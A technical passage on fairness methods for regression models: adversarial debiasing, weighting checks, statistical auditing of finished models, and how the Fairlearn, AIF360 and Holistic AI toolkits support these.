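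Weights can also fail in the opposite way, by having no effect. The developer can check for this by regressing the outcome on the attribute in the weighted training data. The slope should be close to zero. If it isn't, the bins may be too wide or some combinations may be missing. If the slope is zero but the weighted and unweighted models make the same predictions, the network may be fitting every example regardless of its weight. Validation and test errors should be unweighted, because the finished model will make predictions for the actual population.

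An adversary's loss is meaningful only when compared with the loss from guessing. With squared error, guessing the average of the sensitive attribute A gives a loss of Var(A). With cross-entropy and two groups, guessing gives 0.693 if the groups are equal in size and 0.199 if one makes up 5% of the data. A loss near this level can mean that the predictions are fair or the adversary is weak. A loss well above it means that the adversary is doing worse than guessing and needs more training.

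*Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to the open-source Python package Fairlearn, lists several ways training can fail. The predictor may give everyone the same output, its parameters may diverge, or the adversary may become so good that the predictor's gradients vanish. The guide recommends a low, decaying learning rate, regular validation and, for some tabular data, a single hidden layer. It also cites Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to raise the fairness weight gradually while lowering the learning rate faster.

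The guide's example shows how much these settings matter. With nearly default settings, its classifier put 98% of women and 48% of men in Adult's low-earning class. That 49-point gap is about three times as large as the gap in Liu and colleagues' untreated model. Changing the schedule and network reduced the guide's gap to 13 points. However, the tuned example checks its progress on the test data, so its final figures aren't an independent test.

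A related example, Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, stops training when the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80% and each class contains at least 1% of people. The last two conditions help exclude collapsed models. One checkpoint had a gap of 0.00 points but missed the accuracy target, so training continued to the next checkpoint, where the gap was 0.35 points. On the test data, the gap was 3.3 points, above the limit, most likely because the stopping rule used the training data. The disparity budget therefore needs a separate validation set.

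### Auditing the finished model

An audit treats the finished model as fixed and uses data that were not used in training or selection. The auditor trains a new adversary on half of these data, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves. This adversary should be stronger than the one used in training. Fairlearn's examples use an adversary with only three hidden units, so a larger network or an ensemble of decision trees would be a more demanding test. The audit is just as useful for models trained with penalties or weights.

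The fresh adversary's inputs depend on the fairness criterion, as in training. For separation, the auditor compares the adversary's loss with that of a model that receives only the true outcome. If A is continuous, a squared-error adversary has the blind spot described earlier, so the auditor should also predict bands of A and estimate DPVar.

To check whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor can repeat the analysis 199 times, shuffling the attribute A among people each time. If the predictions are independent of A, the real score has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding every shuffled score. To test separation, the auditor should shuffle A only among people with similar outcomes.

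Failing to find a disparity in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. With two groups, a common score for the adversary is the probability that it ranks a random member of group 1 above a random member of group 0, which is 0.5 if it is guessing. With 200 people in each group, chance often produces scores up to about 0.56. A real gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between the groups' predictions gives about the same score, so the crime data's test sets, with around 400 communities, are too small to rule out such a gap.

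Repeating a measurement with a different estimator is also worthwhile. Petrulionyte and colleagues recalculated DPVar for 60 results from their crime experiment, using an ensemble of randomised decision trees instead of a neural network. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.999, which is good evidence that the neural network's estimates were sound.

The rest of the audit concerns quantities that matter to the people affected:

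- **Error by group.** Report each group's MSE and average residual next to the ordinary model's. If the difference between groups shrank because one group's error rose, the comparison will show it. Fairlearn's MetricFrame tool calculates measures by group, and Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* added bootstrapping, which estimates their uncertainty by resampling.
- **Same-outcome gap.** Report it at several outcome levels as well as overall, because opposite gaps can cancel, as they did in the worked example with unequal noise.
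- **Rates above the cut-offs.** For each threshold that someone will use, report the share of each group above it, and repeat this for nearby thresholds.

Comparing selection rates at a high cut-off requires large samples because few people are selected. At the rates of 2.3% and 0.7% in the same example, an auditor with 1,000 people in each group would expect 23 and 7 selections, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the auditor would expect about 5 and 1, too few for a firm conclusion.

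### What the toolkits support

Three open-source Python toolkits cover parts of this work. Besides Fairlearn, they are AIF360, which IBM launched, and the toolkit described in Holistic AI's *Mitigation*. Their support for regression is much thinner than for classification:

| Family | Fairlearn | AIF360 | Holistic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or constraint | Grid search with bounded group loss | Grid search with bounded group loss | Exponentiated gradient |
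| Reweighting before training | No ready-made method | Classification only | Probably classification only |
| Adversary | Yes, for parity or separation | Classification only | Probably classification only |

None of the three includes an HSIC, HGR or DPVar penalty for regression, so developers have to write these themselves or adapt researchers' code.

Fairlearn's *Mitigation* describes grid search as a variant of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm for bounded group loss. It trains one model for each of several preset combinations of group weights and returns a single model, so it avoids randomised predictions. AIF360's version accepts squared or absolute error and works with any regression model that accepts example weights. By default, it tries ten combinations, drops the sensitive attribute from the inputs and selects a model by weighting error and constraint violation equally. A developer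 with a fixed limit on disparity is better off choosing among the candidate models that meet it than relying on that default.

AIF360's reweighting tool uses Kamiran and Calders' rule, which does not work for continuous outcomes. Developers can instead calculate density-based weights separately and pass them to ordinary regression software.

Fairlearn is the only one of the three with a documented adversary for regression, AdversarialFairnessRegressor. It accepts a continuous sensitive attribute but uses squared error as the loss for predicting that attribute, so its results need the additional audit for U-shaped patterns.

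Holistic AI's *Bias Measuring and Mitigation in Regression Tasks* demonstrates exponentiated gradient, which adjusts constraint multipliers over many rounds, and two methods outside the three families. One removes each input's linear correlation with the sensitive attribute before training, and the other applies the barycentre adjustment to finished predictions. Holistic AI marks its overview of methods as under construction, and Fairlearn is also still changing, with version 0.14.0 released on 7 June 2026 according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, so developers should check the documentation for the version they install.
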